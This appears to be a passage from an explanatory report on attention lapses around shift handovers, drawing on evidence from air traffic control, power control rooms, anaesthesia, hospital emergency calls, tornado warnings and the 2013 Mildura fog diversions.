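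Lost situation awareness doesn't set early errors apart from later ones. Among the briefing-linked errors, investigators marked it in 68 of the 95 from the first ten minutes (72%) and 250 of the 360 from later on (69%). It was also no more common in briefing-linked errors than in the others, at 70% for both. Schroeder and colleagues suggest incomplete awareness as an explanation for early errors, and it is the most appealing one because controllers talk of needing time to "get the picture". If it were right, lost awareness should be more common in early errors, but the categories may be too broad to show a difference, as "failed to detect, understand or project" covers most mistakes a person can make with a radar screen.

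The best support comes from the 24 cases in which the form gave details of both the briefing and the loss of awareness. The controller failed to project what would happen next in 18 of them, failed to understand the display in 14 and failed to detect something in 12. This pattern fits a controller who knows the facts but not the plan. Three of these errors happened within about a minute of the controller signing on. The briefing was incomplete in one and not used by the controller in the other two, and all three involved a failure to project what would happen next. Because there was so little time, the problem was probably already developing when the controller took over.

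Some early errors do seem to begin with one controller and end with the next, but 24 detailed cases are too few to show whether such errors are a large share of the total or a handful. There is also no comparable set of detailed cases from controllers who had been at their positions for an hour without a handover, and those controllers may fail to project just as often.

### Two mornings in a power control room

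Building a picture of the situation takes effort. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) recorded some of that effort in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, for which two operators in Brisbane wore heart monitors at work and rated their workload. The control room manages the electricity grid for Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania. Teams work 12-hour shifts and change over at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when each departing operator spends five to ten minutes briefing their replacement.

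The researchers recorded the start of the day shift on two consecutive mornings and normal work on both afternoons, for about an hour each time. Afterwards, the operators rated eight kinds of demand, such as looking, listening and deciding, from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Start of shift, day 1 | Afternoon, day 1 | Start of shift, day 2 | Afternoon, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
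| Operator with less than a year's experience | 90 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Operator with nearly 30 years' experience | 83 | 69 | 84 | 65 |

The experienced operator found both mornings more demanding than the afternoons. The newer operator found the first morning the hardest of the four sessions and the second morning by far the easiest. Their heart rhythms were inconclusive, since the newer operator's suggested a heavier load on both mornings while the experienced operator's barely changed.

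The experienced operator also wore eye-tracking glasses, and on the first morning spent nearly 45% of the time looking at one screen, mostly at a summary of alarms. On the second morning, the operator's attention was more spread out, much as it was on an ordinary afternoon. Afzal and colleagues point out that both operators had just returned from five days off. They had several days of events to catch up on the first morning, and only one night's events on the second.

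Two people on two mornings are far too few to show how handovers generally affect workload, and Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the handover from the effects of the time of day and grid conditions. Nobody counted missed signals, so a heavy workload at the start of the shift may have done no harm.

Even so, the recordings suggest that the difficulty of taking over may depend on how long the person has been away, which the air traffic figures can't show because they treat every handover alike. A controller back from a half-hour break needs to learn only what has changed since she left, but a forecaster returning after five days off may not know that the river has risen or that a visibility sensor has been unreliable since Tuesday. The forecaster isn't watching the airport camera while she reads the log to catch up.

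## Does the handover itself cause the harm that follows?

Patients under general anaesthetic can't say that anything is wrong, so an anaesthetist monitors them throughout the operation. If the operation outlasts the anaesthetist's shift, a colleague may take over. Researchers have compared outcomes with and without such handovers in hundreds of thousands of patients. Researchers in Germany assigned patients at random to have a handover or not, which the air traffic studies could not do.

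### Why difficult operations change hands

In Ontario, an anaesthetist who permanently takes over from a colleague during an operation submits a special billing code. Researchers used this code to identify complete handovers among 313,066 adults who had major surgery there between April 2009 and March 2015, and found 5,941 (1.9%). Within 30 days, 44% of the patients with a complete handover had died, been readmitted to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

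However, the operations with a handover lasted longer (321 minutes on average, against 199 for the rest) and were more often urgent (42% against 27%). An operation that runs long because the patient is bleeding is more likely to outlast a shift and to end badly. This is confounding, in which something else affects both the handover and the outcome, so the two go together even if one doesn't cause the other.

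Confounding alone can produce a gap as large as the one found in Ontario. In the hypothetical hospital below, handovers cause no harm. Complications follow 20% of short operations and 50% of long ones, regardless of who is in charge.

| | Operations with a handover | Complications among them | Operations without a handover | Complications among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
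| Long | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |
| Total | 600 | 270 (45%) | 1,400 | 430 (31%) |

To correct for this, the Ontario researchers gave more weight to patients who had a handover when similar patients usually didn't, and to those who had none when similar patients usually did. In the invented hospital, one short operation in ten has a handover, so each of those counts ten times. Half the long operations have one, so each of those counts twice. The 600 operations with a handover then represent 1,000 short and 1,000 long ones, with a complication rate of 35%. The same procedure gives 35% for operations without a handover, so the gap disappears.

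In Ontario the difference only halved. After weighting for the length, type and urgency of the operation, the patient's age and illnesses, and several other factors, the rates were 35.9% with a handover and 29.1% without, a difference of 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1). The death rate was 1.2 points higher with a handover (0.5 to 2.0).

Weighting can adjust only for recorded factors, and the Ontario data didn't include the surgeon's experience, the hour of the handover or how well the operation was going when the first anaesthetist left. There is some reason to suspect that unrecorded differences contributed to the worse outcomes. The largest increases were in wounds that came apart (from 3.5% to 6.4%) and in bleeding (from 2.2% to 4.7%). An anaesthetist can affect bleeding, but a wound that comes apart seems more likely to reflect difficult surgery or a frail patient.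 The researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory, so they are only suggestive.

Other observational studies don't settle the question. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* linked handovers to more deaths in a study of 102,156 heart operations, but it isn't independent confirmation because it also used Ontario patients from overlapping years. In the United States, *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* found no link. Neither did an earlier analysis of more than 140,000 anaesthetics at one university hospital.

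Adjusting for more factors doesn't always give a better estimate of harm. The review *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* includes a study by Zhang and colleagues, who adjusted for many factors, including low blood pressure during the operation. They still found 24% higher odds of major heart complications within a week (interval 3% to 50%). But if a poor handover caused some of the low blood pressure, adjusting for it would hide part of the harm.

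### What happened when researchers chose at random

When handovers are assigned at random, an operation's difficulty can't affect whether it includes one. HandiCAP, the trial reported in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022), enrolled 1,817 patients at 12 German centres between June 2019 and June 2021. Nearly all of them had severe illnesses, and their surgeons expected the operation to take at least two hours. The researchers randomly assigned 908 to a complete handover and 909 to none. In the first group, the handover typically took place 144 minutes after the anaesthetic started.

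| | Ontario, after weighting | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Death, readmission or major complication, with a handover | 35.9% | 30% |
| The same, without a handover | 29.1% | 33% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 6.8 higher (4.5 to 9.1 higher) | 2.5 lower (6.8 lower to 1.9 higher) |
| Difference in deaths, in points (95% interval) | 1.2 higher (0.5 to 2.0 higher) | 1.3 lower (2.8 lower to 0.2 higher) |

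The Ontario and German estimates disagree either because hidden confounding inflated the Ontario figure or because the German handovers were safer. Chance is a poor explanation, since estimates this far apart would occur only about once in 5,000 times if the true effect were the same in both places. The choice of outcomes doesn't explain the disagreement either, because MedPath's copy of the trial's registration lists nearly the same complications as the Ontario study.

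There are good reasons to think the trial's handovers were somewhat safer. Melanie Meersch-Dini, an anaesthetist at University Hospital Münster, discussed the trial in a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials. The trial included no surgery at night or at weekends, when she thinks fatigue and stress may matter more. None of the hospitals had a standard handover protocol, but the researchers told staff what to pass on, which is more guidance than many staff get. In Germany a senior anaesthetist also supervises three or four operating theatres, so someone who already knew the patient may have remained in charge, whereas in Ontario one physician usually looks after one patient directly.

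The planned handovers in the trial also lacked the problems that force unplanned ones. In ordinary practice, an anaesthetist may leave because she is ill or exhausted, or because the operation has run hours late. Anaesthetists in the trial left because they were randomly assigned to do so, probably with a colleague ready to replace them.

Even so, for scheduled daytime surgery the trial is much better evidence than the cohort. The Ontario estimate implied one extra bad outcome for every 15 handovers, whereas the least favourable end of HandiCAP's interval implies one for every 53. Confounding probably explains much of the difference. The trial provides much less evidence about emergency operations handed over at night.

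HandiCAP also measured a net effect. A handover can lose information, but it can also replace a tired person with a rested one. If these two effects were about the same size, the trial would show no difference even though a poor briefing had harmed some patients.

### When nurses call for help

On a hospital ward, unlike in an operating theatre, nobody watches one patient continuously. Many hospitals therefore have a medical emergency team of intensive care staff, whom ward nurses and doctors can call when a patient deteriorates. Hospitals log the time of each call, so researchers can compare these times with those of shift changes.

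Jones, Bates and colleagues (2005) counted 2,568 medical emergency team calls at the Austin Hospital in Melbourne over about four years (*Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team*). Nurses handed over at 07:00, 13:00 and 21:00. The three one-hour periods centred on those times had 401 calls, about 80 more than three average hours, so a call was 1.25 times as likely around handover.

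When patients fall ill is unlikely to depend on the nursing roster, so the rise presumably reflects when staff notice problems or decide to act. Some patients may have been ill for a while until a scheduled check revealed it, as it would have whichever nurse made it. Alternatively, the incoming nurse may have noticed something that the outgoing nurse had seen and dismissed.

In Melbourne, calls rose in the half-hour before each handover, but if incoming nurses were responsible, calls should rise after they take over. Calls also rose in the half-hour after the routine observations that nurses made every four hours. Jones and colleagues conclude that many of these patients had probably been ill for some time before anyone checked them.

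Their busiest half-hour does not fit either explanation well. It ran from 20:00 to 20:30, ending half an hour before the evening handover and falling between the observations at 18:00 and 22:00. Nurses may have been going round to gather information for the handover, or they may have wanted to deal with problems before they left. *Conceptualizing handover strategies at change of shift in the emergency department* (Lawrence, Tomolo and colleagues, 2008) describes staff doing the second, chasing test results and hurrying patients on to wards so that they would have fewer cases to pass on. If ward nurses do the same, some of the calls before a handover are about patients whose condition was already known, and the nurses called sooner because their shift was about to end.

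Conway, Tegtmeyer and colleagues (2020), in *Diurnal Variation in Medical Emergency Team Calls*, looked for a fresh-observer effect at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Nurses there visited each bedside at handover, and the researchers expected them to find children whose deterioration had gone unnoticed. Of 3,115 calls, 34.3% came in the two hours after a possible shift change and 32.8% in the two hours before, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). Shifts could change at four times a day, so each set of two-hour periods covered a third of the day, and both shares are close to what we would expect if the timing of calls were unrelated to shifts.

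The test was rather crude, though. Some nurses worked eight-hour shifts and others twelve, and Conway and colleagues didn't know when each patient changed nurse. They also used a two-hour window, so a 25% rise confined to half an hour would increase the total by only about 6%, which they could easily have missed.

In *Impact of nighttime Rapid Response Team activation on outcomes of hospitalized patients*, Fernando, Reardon and colleagues (2018) studied 6,023 patients in Ottawa who had a rapid response team call. The odds of dying in hospital were highest for calls between 06:00 and 07:00 and between 23:00 and midnight, which coincide with changes of ward staff. The odds were 30% and 34% higher, respectively, than for calls just after noon.

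Calls came later at night, when 73% of patients had a call within an hour of the first worrying sign, compared with 81% by day. But Fernando and colleagues adjusted for their estimate of this delay, so nurses finding patients late shouldn't explain the extra deaths. They also compared 23 separate hours with noon, and chance alone would normally make about one of them stand out. Two hours that match the shift changes are suggestive, but they are weak evidence that handovers cause harm.

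A comparison between wards supports the idea that calls depend on how often staff check patients. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* (Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson, 2016) describes a study in which 62% of calls from unmonitored wards came by day, compared with 59% from monitored wards and 47% from intensive care. Calls followed the staff's working day less where patients were watched more closely. Differences between the patients, or in how readily each unit called for help, could also have contributed.

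The studies support the missed-patient explanation more than the fresh-observer explanation. The Melbourne log didn't record who made each call. A better test would record that, along with the patient's earlier readings. If the outgoing nurse had written down a dangerously low blood pressure and done nothing, and the incoming nurse called the team, the call would be due to a fresh observer. If nobody had taken a reading for four hours, it would be due to the check itself.

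The fresh observer is still a reasonable idea for weather offices. A night of harmless mist may have made the outgoing forecaster's criterion stricter, and her replacement hasn't sat through that night, though he may have seen many others like it, as had the man with twelve years' experience of September mornings.

### Lost information and withdrawn attention

A handover can cause a lapse in two ways. Information can get lost, such as the invented weather office's plan to keep checking the airport camera, and the loss could still matter an hour later. The briefing can also draw attention away from the airport, but only while the two forecasters are talking.

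Rickard, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical handover communication at maternity shift changes and women's safety in Banjul*, measured the loss of information directly. They observed 110 shift changes in three Gambian hospitals and compared each briefing with a list of 28 items. Staff passed on six of these items for a typical woman and mentioned a plan for her care in only 45% of cases. They left out 179 of the 845 women, and for some of the others the whole briefing was a remark such as "you know her". At five of the changes, staff had gone home before their replacements arrived, so the ward lost their attention as well as their information.

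Rickard and colleagues didn't follow the women to see who came to harm, so nobody can say how many of the missing items mattered. They found that longer handovers conveyed more information, but longer handovers may also leave less time for watching if the same people do both. Tomás, Soares and colleagues (2025) report in *The influence of nursing handover on nurses' mental health* that nursing handovers typically last between 18 and 50 minutes, and that nurses met in a staff room or office in most of the studies they reviewed. With three handovers a day, some of the staff are away from the patients for between 54 minutes and two and a half hours. A standard format such as I-PASS can improve what nurses tell each other, but somebody still has to stay on the ward during the handover.

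The anaesthesia studies did not separate the effects of lost information, divided attention and any benefit from a rested replacement. Attention probably suffers less in an operating theatre than on a ward, because the outgoing anaesthetist keeps looking after the patient while giving the briefing. The emergency-team studies provide some evidence about when patients get attention, but none about what one nurse told another.

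*Impact of intensive care unit admission during handover on mortality* aims more directly at attention by comparing patients admitted within half an hour of the doctors' 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. handovers with patients admitted at other times. The unit had as many staff at night and at weekends as by day, which removes one common source of confounding. But a new patient in intensive care is hard to overlook, so the design tests whether doctors can cope with an interruption, not whether they notice a subtle change on a screen, as a forecaster must.

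### How far a patient resembles a forecast

A ward nurse and a forecaster both watch something that is usually stable, and both have numerical limits for taking action. In Melbourne, nurses could call the team if a patient's heart rate fell below 40 or rose above 130, just as a forecaster amends a forecast when visibility crosses a threshold. Nurses could also call simply because they were worried, as a forecaster may amend before conditions reach the limit.

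But the nurse usually has to take the readings. *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards* found that staff took them in two to four rounds a day, with a lull on every ward between midnight and five. Airport instruments report automatically, so a weather office is more like a monitored ward. Handovers there should reveal fewer changes that nobody had measured, but they could still reveal changes that had been on the screen for some time without anyone noticing.

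A forecaster also has a published prediction to check, which a nurse usually lacks. People tend to check software less often when it is reliable, and none of these hospital studies tested how that habit affects a handover.

Confounding would also take a different form in a weather office. Forecasters change shifts at fixed times, so a scheduled handover isn't a sign that the weather has turned difficult. A conscientious forecaster may even stay late on a bad morning, so the hardest cases might change hands less often than the easy ones. The larger problem is still that a six o'clock shift change coincides with valley fog. One office could choose at random each week whether to change shifts at six or eight, then compare its amendment delays at the same hour of the morning with and without a handover. This would avoid relying on a comparison between offices that change shifts at different times.

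## When do weather forecasters miss fast-changing weather?

Evidence from hospitals and air traffic centres can only suggest what happens in a weather office. Weather services have their own records, which give the time of every forecast, warning and observation. How much an analyst can learn about lapses from these records depends on which event they start timing from.

### Two ways to time an amendment

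In *NAV CANADA's TAF Amendment Response Time Verification*, Stanski, Leganchuk and colleagues describe how Canada has timed amendments to its airport forecasts in both directions. They combine the methods into a single measure called amendment response time.

The backward method starts with an amendment and looks back for the observation that triggered it, and the response time is the gap between the two. This method also includes amendments that forecasters issued before the weather required them.

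In the forward method, the analyst starts with an observation that doesn't fit the latest forecast, then looks for a later response. Either an amendment or a later observation that fits the forecast again counts as a response. If neither comes, the analyst records "no response".

For the fog at the invented airport, both methods give 22 minutes between the extra observation and the amendment. But if the forecaster never saw the flag, only the forward method would count her lapse, because the backward method starts from an amendment and there would be none.

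An office that relied on the backward method could therefore appear to improve while it got worse. These figures are made up:

| | Changes that needed an amendment | Amended | Average time to amend | Never amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20 | 18 | 20 minutes | 2 |
| July | 20 | 12 | 15 minutes | 8 |

The office was five minutes faster in July when measured back from each response to the weather change that prompted it, but it missed four times as many changes when measured forward from each change. This could easily happen in a busy month if forecasters dealt quickly with the obvious changes and overlooked the rest.

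The forward method has its own weaknesses. If mist cuts the visibility for 25 minutes and then clears, a forecaster who watched it and rightly left the forecast alone gets the same credit as one who never noticed it. The method also overlooks some of the best work, because when a forecaster amends the forecast before fog arrives, the observation fits the new forecast and there is no delay to measure. These gaps are a good reason to use both methods, as the Canadians do.

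Stanski and colleagues publish monthly and quarterly results for each airport, grouped by the office that issues the forecast. They also break down the responses by the type of change that called for an amendment.

### Do outbreaks show that busy forecasters see more?

For American tornado statistics, analysts start with a tornado and check whether a warning was in force where and when it struck. The share of tornadoes with such a warning is the probability of detection, and the time from the warning to the touchdown is the lead time.

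Chamberlain, Flournoy and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Tornado Warning Performance during Individual Storm Life Cycles*, cite earlier work in which the probability of detecting a tornado was 80% in outbreaks, when many tornadoes occur close together, and 59% at other times. Forecasters are also less likely to warn in advance of the first tornado of the day.

This seems to contradict the idea that a heavy workload makes people miss things. A forecaster may have several dangerous storms to follow during an outbreak, with a warning to write for each, but only one storm on a quieter day.

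But storms in an outbreak also tend to be stronger and better organised, which makes them easier to recognise on radar, and the forecaster has good reason to expect tornadoes. Suppose a certain radar pattern is 20 times as common in storms that are about to produce a tornado as in storms that aren't. If one storm in 100 produces a tornado, seeing the pattern raises the chance to about 17%. If one storm in ten does, the same pattern raises it to 69%. A forecaster who sees the same pattern and pays equal attention in both cases can therefore sensibly warn in the second and wait in the first.

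Offices may also bring in extra staff when they expect an outbreak, so each forecaster's workload might not rise even though the total does.

Chamberlain and colleagues then studied individual storms, matching 3,991 tornadoes from 75 outbreaks between 2008 and 2014 with the storms that produced them. The daytime and night-time figures for middle and last tornadoes in this table are calculated from the differences they report.

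| Tornado's place in its storm | Detected | Detected by day | Detected at night | Median lead time when warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of several | 67.7% | 70.6% | 61.9% | 16 minutes |
| Middle | 84.9% | 89.3% | 79.1% | 19 minutes |
| Last of several | 78.2% | 80.7% | 74.9% | 18 minutes |
| Only one | 55.8% | Not given | 6.5 points lower than by day | 15 minutes |

The jump from first to middle tornadoes is the largest, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Only storms with at least three tornadoes have a middle one, so the storms that produced the most tornadoes dominate that row. The first and last rows, which differ by 10.5 points, are easier to compare because every storm with two or more tornadoes contributes one tornado to each.

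By the time a storm produces its last tornado, the forecaster knows what the storm can do. She may also have less to notice, because a second tornado that touches down ten minutes after the first, inside a warning that is still in force, counts as detected even if nobody has looked at the radar since. Some of the improvement in detection may therefore come from earlier warnings rather than closer attention.

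The figures also leave out false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether sensitivity improved or the criterion became looser. Chamberlain and colleagues describe a change in the opposite direction after the National Weather Service began issuing shorter warnings in 2012. A smaller share of warnings proved false, but the probability of detection fell substantially and overall skill hardly changed. A stricter criterion would produce roughly this pattern, which coincided with a change in how the service issued warnings, not with any known decline in attention.

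The difference between day and night is harder to attribute to expectation. Detection was lower at night by 8.7 points for first tornadoes and by 10.2 points for middle ones, when forecasters already knew the storm was producing tornadoes. Tiredness could explain some of this, but so could a different mix of storms or darkness, which makes tornadoes harder for people on the ground to see and report. "Night" here means sunset to sunrise, so it includes early evening, when some forecasters may have been at work for only a few hours.

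The records contain little information about how late the late warnings were. The database lists a lead time of zero for 956 of the 3,991 tornadoes, even if the true figure was negative. A warning issued at touchdown therefore looks the same as one issued ten minutes later, although a study of lapses would need to know that detection delay.

The outbreak figures suggest that strong signals and a forecaster who expects them can outweigh whatever harm extra work does. This doesn't contradict the workload experiments, because the faults in those stayed equally easy to see as people were given more to do. To measure the harm from extra work, researchers would have to compare similar storms with similar histories, some that had a forecaster's full attention and some that shared it with three other storms.

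### What forecasters blame

Since 2004 the training branch of the National Weather Service has taught nearly every American forecaster a method called root-cause analysis. The forecaster takes one event and works back to the causes that, if removed, would have prevented it. An event usually has several such causes, and one missed winter weather warning had fourteen.

*Communication During the Warning Process*, by Morris and Quoetone, drew on a collection of more than 2,000 of these analyses. The trainers had sorted each cause into science, technology or human factors. The missed events included 146 tornadoes, 133 severe thunderstorm winds, 90 flash floods and 50 hailstorms. Across the four hazards, nearly two-thirds of the causes were human factors.

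Morris and Quoetone also report 19 analyses of tornado warnings that came in time. Human factors made up 55% of the causes of those successes, so people evidently matter a great deal whether a warning succeeds or fails. Human causes made up a somewhat larger share in the failures, but 19 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

The two-thirds figure is also a share of causes, not events, so it depends on how forecasters list them. A forecaster who records one misunderstanding with a colleague as three steps adds three human causes to the total, while one who writes "poor radar coverage" adds one technological cause.

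A bigger problem is that the forecasters chose which events to analyze, as assignments for a training course. The trainers kept the analyses anonymous, which probably made them more honest but not more representative. Forecasters may well have chosen events with an instructive story. If a forecaster missed a tornado because she was looking at another storm, the analysis would be short, and she may never have found out why she missed it. The collection therefore can't show what proportion of all missed warnings had human causes, or how often attention failed.

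Morris and Quoetone discuss only one human factor in detail, communication. Poor communication or teamwork, together with a lack of reports from storm spotters, accounted for 28% of the human causes across the four hazards. They give no figures for workload, fatigue or shift change when discussing the counts. The communication figure may include some of these cases, because a forecaster who was too busy to phone the next office would be counted there. They mention shift schedules only as a reason the people on duty keep changing, and add that few studies have examined how forecasters in an office work together.

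Heavy workload can keep forecasters from getting the reports they need, as happened during the floods of September 2009 in the south-eastern United States. Forecasters at the office in Peachtree City, Georgia, had little time to ask the affected counties what was happening. When they did call the emergency centres, they were told, "We're too busy to talk to you." The forecasters underestimated the flooding, as did the media and residents, and the official review treats the lack of reports as a reason.

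Attentive forecasters can also fail to warn of a flood if reports of it don't reach them. In June 1990 a flash flood killed 26 people in Shadyside, Ohio. Local officials passed on very little information, and the National Weather Service didn't learn of the flood until four hours after its peak.

When a storm crosses from one office's area of responsibility into another's, it passes between forecasters in the middle of their shifts, which is close to a handover. According to another review, the offices in Nashville and Louisville didn't coordinate over a tornado warning for Allen County during a tornado outbreak in February 2008. After a later tornado, reviewers recommended that offices contact each other whenever severe weather crosses between their areas.

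### Fog at Mildura

On 18 June 2013, fog over southern Australia surprised the crews of two Boeing 737s and the people advising them. The ATSB's *Landing below minima due to fog involving Boeing 737s, VH-YIR and VH-VYK* (2016) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute.

A Virgin Australia flight from Brisbane and a Qantas flight from Sydney were heading to Adelaide with a total of 243 people on board. The forecast available when they left showed no fog, so neither had to carry enough fuel to reach another airport after trying to land. At 07:00 the Bureau of Meteorology added a 30% chance of fog. At 08:00 it forecast that fog would form and clear by 09:00, before either flight was due. The fog stayed, and the Bureau did not issue a trend forecast without fog for Adelaide until 12:30.

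Both crews turned towards Mildura, an inland airport where the latest observations were good. All times here are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:58 | Amended Mildura forecast: spells of cloud at 600 ft possible until 10:00, no fog |
| 09:00 | Observation at Mildura: visibility over 10 km, cloud at 3,900 ft |
| 09:02 | New forecast, valid from 10:00: no fog or low cloud |
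| 09:04 | Virgin crew decides to divert |
| 09:13 | Qantas crew decides to divert |
| 09:16 | Air ambulance pilot leaving Mildura reports cloud at 400 ft |
| 09:18 | Special observation: cloud at 200 ft |
| 09:32 | Special observation: visibility 2,100 metres in mist |
| 09:46 | Qantas aircraft lands |
| 09:48 | First special observation of fog: visibility 900 metres |
| 09:52 | Amended forecast: mist, with a 30% chance of fog |
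| 10:14 | Virgin aircraft lands in fog at the second attempt |

Both aircraft landed in conditions below the legal minimum because they had too little fuel to go anywhere else. The Virgin aircraft had 612 kg of fuel left, less than its required reserve, and only 18 kg of that was in the right wing tank.

The amended forecast came 34 minutes after the special observation of cloud at 200 ft, but only four minutes after the first special observation of fog. The response time depends on which observation should have triggered an amendment. In either case, the amendment was too late for the Qantas crew, who had already been on the ground for six minutes.

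The forecasters seem to have kept Mildura in mind. They assessed the airport at about 08:30 and thought low cloud was more likely than fog. They also expected conditions to improve from 10:00, because the wind was turning southerly and southerly winds rarely bring fog or low cloud there. At about 09:00 the instruments began to detect patches of cloud at 400 ft, and a satellite image showed a bank of low cloud to the south. The forecasters decided the existing forecast still covered these conditions.

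Visibility then fell from about 28 km to one kilometre in six minutes. Air traffic control rang to ask about conditions, and the forecaster called the Bureau's airport observer before amending the forecast. The account is consistent with people looking at the right evidence but expecting different weather. However, it doesn't show when the forecaster first saw the 09:18 observation, so we can't tell how much of the 34 minutes passed before the forecaster noticed it and how much was spent deciding what to do.

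### Where the information stopped

Some of the new information was available well before the crews received it. Virgin's flight-following staff saw the 07:00 change to the Adelaide forecast and decided not to send it to the crew. When the 08:00 forecast arrived, the airline's own meteorologist rang the Bureau, where the forecaster still expected the fog to clear by 09:00. The staff again did not contact the crew. The ATSB thinks the crew would probably have continued anyway, as the Qantas crew did with the same forecast.

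Qantas sent the 07:00 forecast to its crew about 45 minutes late, according to the ATSB's *Weather related operational event involving Boeing 737s VH-YIR and VH-VYK* (2013). The airline normally held back messages while pilots were taxiing and climbing, to avoid distracting them.

The Virgin crew also had a small failure to hand over information. At 08:38, while the first officer was out of the cockpit, the captain heard on the radio that visibility at Adelaide was down to 500 metres. The captain didn't mention it when the first officer returned. The crew reported that they first learned of the fog six minutes after that radio call, when a controller told them directly.

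At 09:16, the ambulance pilot departing Mildura told an air traffic controller about the low cloud. The ATSB thinks the pilot was probably giving the height above sea level, which would put the cloud only about 230 ft above the airport. The controller did not pass the report to the Bureau or to the two crews when they came onto the frequency. The controller was dealing with five aircraft converging on Mildura, and also thought the report differed little from the forecast of cloud at 600 ft.

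The special observations did not appear automatically on the controller's screen. In 2009 Airservices Australia had stopped sending them to controllers for airports where pilots could hear the weather on an automatic radio broadcast. New automatic stations had been producing so many of these reports that they significantly increased controllers' workload. That morning, Mildura's broadcast was out of order, so the arriving pilots couldn't use it.

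When the traffic eased, the controller looked up the latest observation and read it out at 09:36, while both crews were talking on another frequency. By then the Virgin aircraft could no longer return to Adelaide. The ATSB calculated that at 09:18 it had only about five minutes left to turn back. The Qantas crew had longer, but either aircraft would have needed an emergency automatic landing in Adelaide's fog.

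The controller's workload therefore played a documented part. The ATSB accepted the explanation because the rules told controllers to put keeping aircraft apart ahead of passing on weather. In its analysis, the ATSB doesn't attribute the late forecast to the forecaster's workload. The Bureau's handbook ranked amendments for airports like Mildura below several other jobs, but the ATSB doesn't report that another job delayed this amendment.

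The ATSB mentions no change of shift in its analysis or findings. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the section on personnel covers pilots, airline staff and controllers but not the Bureau's forecasters. The investigators judged that fatigue was unlikely to have affected the pilots, but gave no similar assessment for the forecasters.

To check how unusual the morning was, the ATSB also reviewed conditions and forecasts at Mildura between 2009 and 2013. Conditions were too poor for landing about 1% of the time, and in roughly a tenth of that time the forecast had given pilots no reason to plan for another airport. Forecasters more often predicted poor conditions that didn't arrive. *Two Boeing 737s land below minima after diverting due to fog* (ATSB, 2016) describes fog as rare and hard to forecast reliably in certain places and weather patterns. Missing it once under those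 conditions is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster was inattentive.

### When a late warning has a positive lead time

The best recent source for the US as a whole is *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). The inspector general of the US Department of Commerce commissioned it from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an independent research organisation.

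The National Weather Service has three annual goals for its tornado warnings: to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, to provide at least 13 minutes of lead time, and to keep false alarms to no more than 71% of warnings. It calculates the detection rate by averaging the proportion of each tornado's track that its warnings covered. It met the false-alarm goal in nine of the 12 years starting in 2011 but consistently fell short on detection and lead time.

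That record doesn't point to a strict criterion, because even the goal allows seven warnings in ten to be false.

Since late 2007, the National Weather Service has calculated lead time by dividing each tornado into one-minute segments, finding the lead time for each and taking the average. This method gives some credit to warnings issued after the tornado has touched down. The government's public website describes lead time more simply, as the time between the warning and the tornado.

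Bewley and colleagues illustrate this with a tornado near Dallas in December 2022. It lasted 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after touchdown. The lead time at touchdown was zero, but the official method gave 2.65 minutes. That figure fits an average of 17 readings, one for each minute from 0 to 16. The first eight are zero and the other nine rise from one to nine minutes, for a total of 45 minutes.

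This method raises the average most for long-lasting tornadoes. If a forecaster is again seven minutes late, but the tornado lasts 40 minutes and her warning covers the rest of its path, the readings run up to 33 minutes and average 13.7. That average would exceed the national goal even though the first people in the tornado's path received no advance warning.

The official method raised the national average lead time since 2017 by 0.85 minutes, or 12%. This distorts the overall trend only modestly, but it is a much more serious problem for anyone looking for lapses, because the method turns a late detection into a positive lead time.

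Performance varied widely between offices, even where tornadoes were about equally common, so the number of tornadoes alone probably doesn't explain the differences. Bewley and colleagues didn't attribute them to workload, staffing or shifts in their findings. They also found that the National Weather Service hadn't measured how any of ten research projects affected its performance after it put them into use. If detection improved in an office that had new software and more staff, it would be hard to tell which had helped.

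### Nights without a forecaster

The evaluation covers 12 years, ending well before 2025, when buyouts and firings left a growing number of American forecast offices unable to cover the night. The office in Jackson, Kentucky, had only nine of its 13 meteorologist positions filled, according to the Daily Herald's *Staff cuts forced this forecast office to shut overnight*, and would normally have closed by midnight.

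In May 2025 a likely tornado hit Somerset and London, two towns in the office's area, late on a Friday evening. Storms that day killed at least 14 people in Kentucky. Understaffing is an unlikely explanation for the deaths, because the office called in all its meteorologists. The staff had seen the danger coming days earlier and staggered their shifts. Christian Cassell, one of the lead meteorologists, said they were "very well staffed for the entirety of the event".

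The depleted office coped by shifting staff effort from other days, which works when the forecast gives enough notice. The case therefore can't show what happens when an office stays short of people. The danger is greater on a night that looks harmless, when nobody has arranged extra cover and the storm produces a single tornado. Even during outbreaks, tornadoes that were the only one from their storm had the lowest chance of a warning.

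Closing an office overnight may also create two handovers, if a neighbouring office takes over at midnight and returns responsibility in the morning. For several hours, a forecaster who knows the area less well would watch it along with her own. These concerns are reasonable, but they are inferred from how the work is organised rather than measured.

In 2021 the Bureau of Meteorology moved the work of its dedicated Sydney Airport unit to its aviation forecasting centres. In a confidential report that became the ATSB's *Incorrect and late weather forecasting at Sydney*, several Sydney air traffic controllers said that forecasts of weather systems now arrived, on average, ten minutes after the weather. The Bureau replied that it was meeting the agreed standards for timeliness.

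Neither side published the times behind its claim. Both could be right if the agreement covers when scheduled forecasts go out and the controllers are referring to sudden changes. A log of observations and amendments, recorded as they happened before and after the move, would largely settle the question.

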